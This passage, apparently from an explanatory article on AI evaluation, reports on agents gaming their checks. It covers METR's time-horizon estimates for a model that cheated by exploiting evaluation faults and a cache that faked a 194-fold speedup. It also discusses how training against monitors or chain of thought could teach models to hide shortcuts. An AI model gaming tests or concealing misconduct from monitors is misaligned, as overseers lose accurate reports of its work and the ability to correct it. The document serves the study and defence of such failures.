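Exploitation of a check also makes it harder to measure what an agent can do. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled people's working time, that it completes half the time. It is not how long the model can work unattended, and models usually finish much faster than people do. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

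P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where h is the time horizon and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the evaluation or uses a method that the task forbids. Using its standard harness, METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated those runs.

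| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | How often the model succeeds within the rules, given how often it cheats |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | How often the model succeeds in runs where METR detected no cheating |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported | How often the model gets a pass by any means |

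Counting cheating runs as failures measures how often the model succeeds within the rules, which is what a company that will reject any work obtained by cheating wants to know. But it may understate what the model could do, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the runs creates the same problem as discarding runs that a time limit stopped. If the model cheats mostly on tasks it finds hard, the remaining runs make it look too capable. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. Counting the runs as successes measures the model's ability to satisfy the scoring program, including by cheating.

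METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. It relied instead on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI, and concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones at software and research tasks. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

METR's result does not show whether training caused the cheating, and METR notes that prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats. Training can inflate benchmark scores even without cheating. Writing for METR, one of the time horizon method's main authors explains that developers can train models on any task a program can grade, and that they do so extensively. This makes it hard to create automatically graded tasks that don't overstate how well models do on real work.

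### Training on the judged quantity itself

These problems can affect checks meant to measure J itself, not only proxies. If a check did measure J itself, E would always be zero, and training the agent to raise M would train it to raise J. But an agent gets its reward from a particular program on a particular computer, which may not measure what it is supposed to. The cache that made an encryption function look 194 times faster exploited a speed test, even though speed was part of what the researchers wanted to measure.

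An instrument can also be accurate over only part of its range. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind is stronger than the gauge was designed for. A test program might time ordinary functions correctly but round very short times down to zero. Nobody would notice until training produced functions fast enough for their times to be rounded to zero.

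Developers can make a check harder to exploit by running it where the agent can't change its code or read the expected answers. The Qwen team removed later changes from each software project's history, because those changes could reveal the fix, and turned off network access when a task didn't need it. The team found these measures useful but not sufficient, because a more capable agent may find exploits that nobody had anticipated.

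Training on one requirement can also harm the others. If a team rewards changes of under 200 lines, a line count measures that requirement exactly, but the agent may learn to meet it by leaving out tests or error handling, which the team also wanted but the check doesn't measure.

### Checks outside the training loop

A *held-out check* is one that a team does not use for training or selection. Suppose a second judge scores the run that the first judge selected as the best of 100. If both judges' errors are normally distributed and independent, the first score will average 35.5 and the second 17.7, which is the run's expected quality. The second score is accurate on average only because it was not used to select the run. If the team keeps trying new runs until the second judge also gives a high score, it is selecting for that judge's errors too.

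The human evaluation of web pages is a good example of a held-out check. The Qwen team chose training examples using the judge that operated the pages, then had people evaluate the trained model's work. The improvement from 78 to 84 is therefore better evidence than a higher score from the judge would be, although it comes from one version of one model.

Teams can also apply new checks to saved runs. When Sediqin and colleagues reran the scoring programs on agents' saved output, some recorded passes scored zero. On Terminal-Bench, 42.2% of 180 recorded passes met all four of the researchers' conditions for trusting a result. The others failed mainly because repeated runs gave inconsistent results, so this figure is not an estimate of how often agents cheated.

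Periodic relabelling tests whether the old error rates still apply. The Qwen team's regular review of new runs partly did this, because it could reveal shortcuts that had appeared since the last review. But it prioritized runs that had passed the tests or triggered the monitor, so it was less likely to find good work that the tests had wrongly failed. The reviewer was also an AI agent, which may have missed some of the same things as the monitor. To get new error rates, a team needs people to label a random sample of the current agent's runs, including some that failed.

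Keeping a check out of training can also preserve its value as a warning. METR praised OpenAI for not training GPT-5.6 Sol against its *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before answering. Penalising a model for writing about cheating could teach it to cheat without writing about it. METR found it reassuring that the model's misconduct was fairly easy to see, because this suggested OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. This is METR's judgment, not the result of an experiment comparing models trained both ways.

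The Qwen team did the opposite and used its monitor in training, apparently with great success. The share of all runs with a detected shortcut, including runs that failed the tests, was 37.8% without the monitor and 1.3% with it. This drop is hard to interpret, because a model that had learned shortcuts the monitor could not recognise would produce the same result. A team could train with one monitor and use another only to audit the results. It would have to replace the second monitor periodically, because each time developers change the training in response to an audit, they select for agents that pass it.
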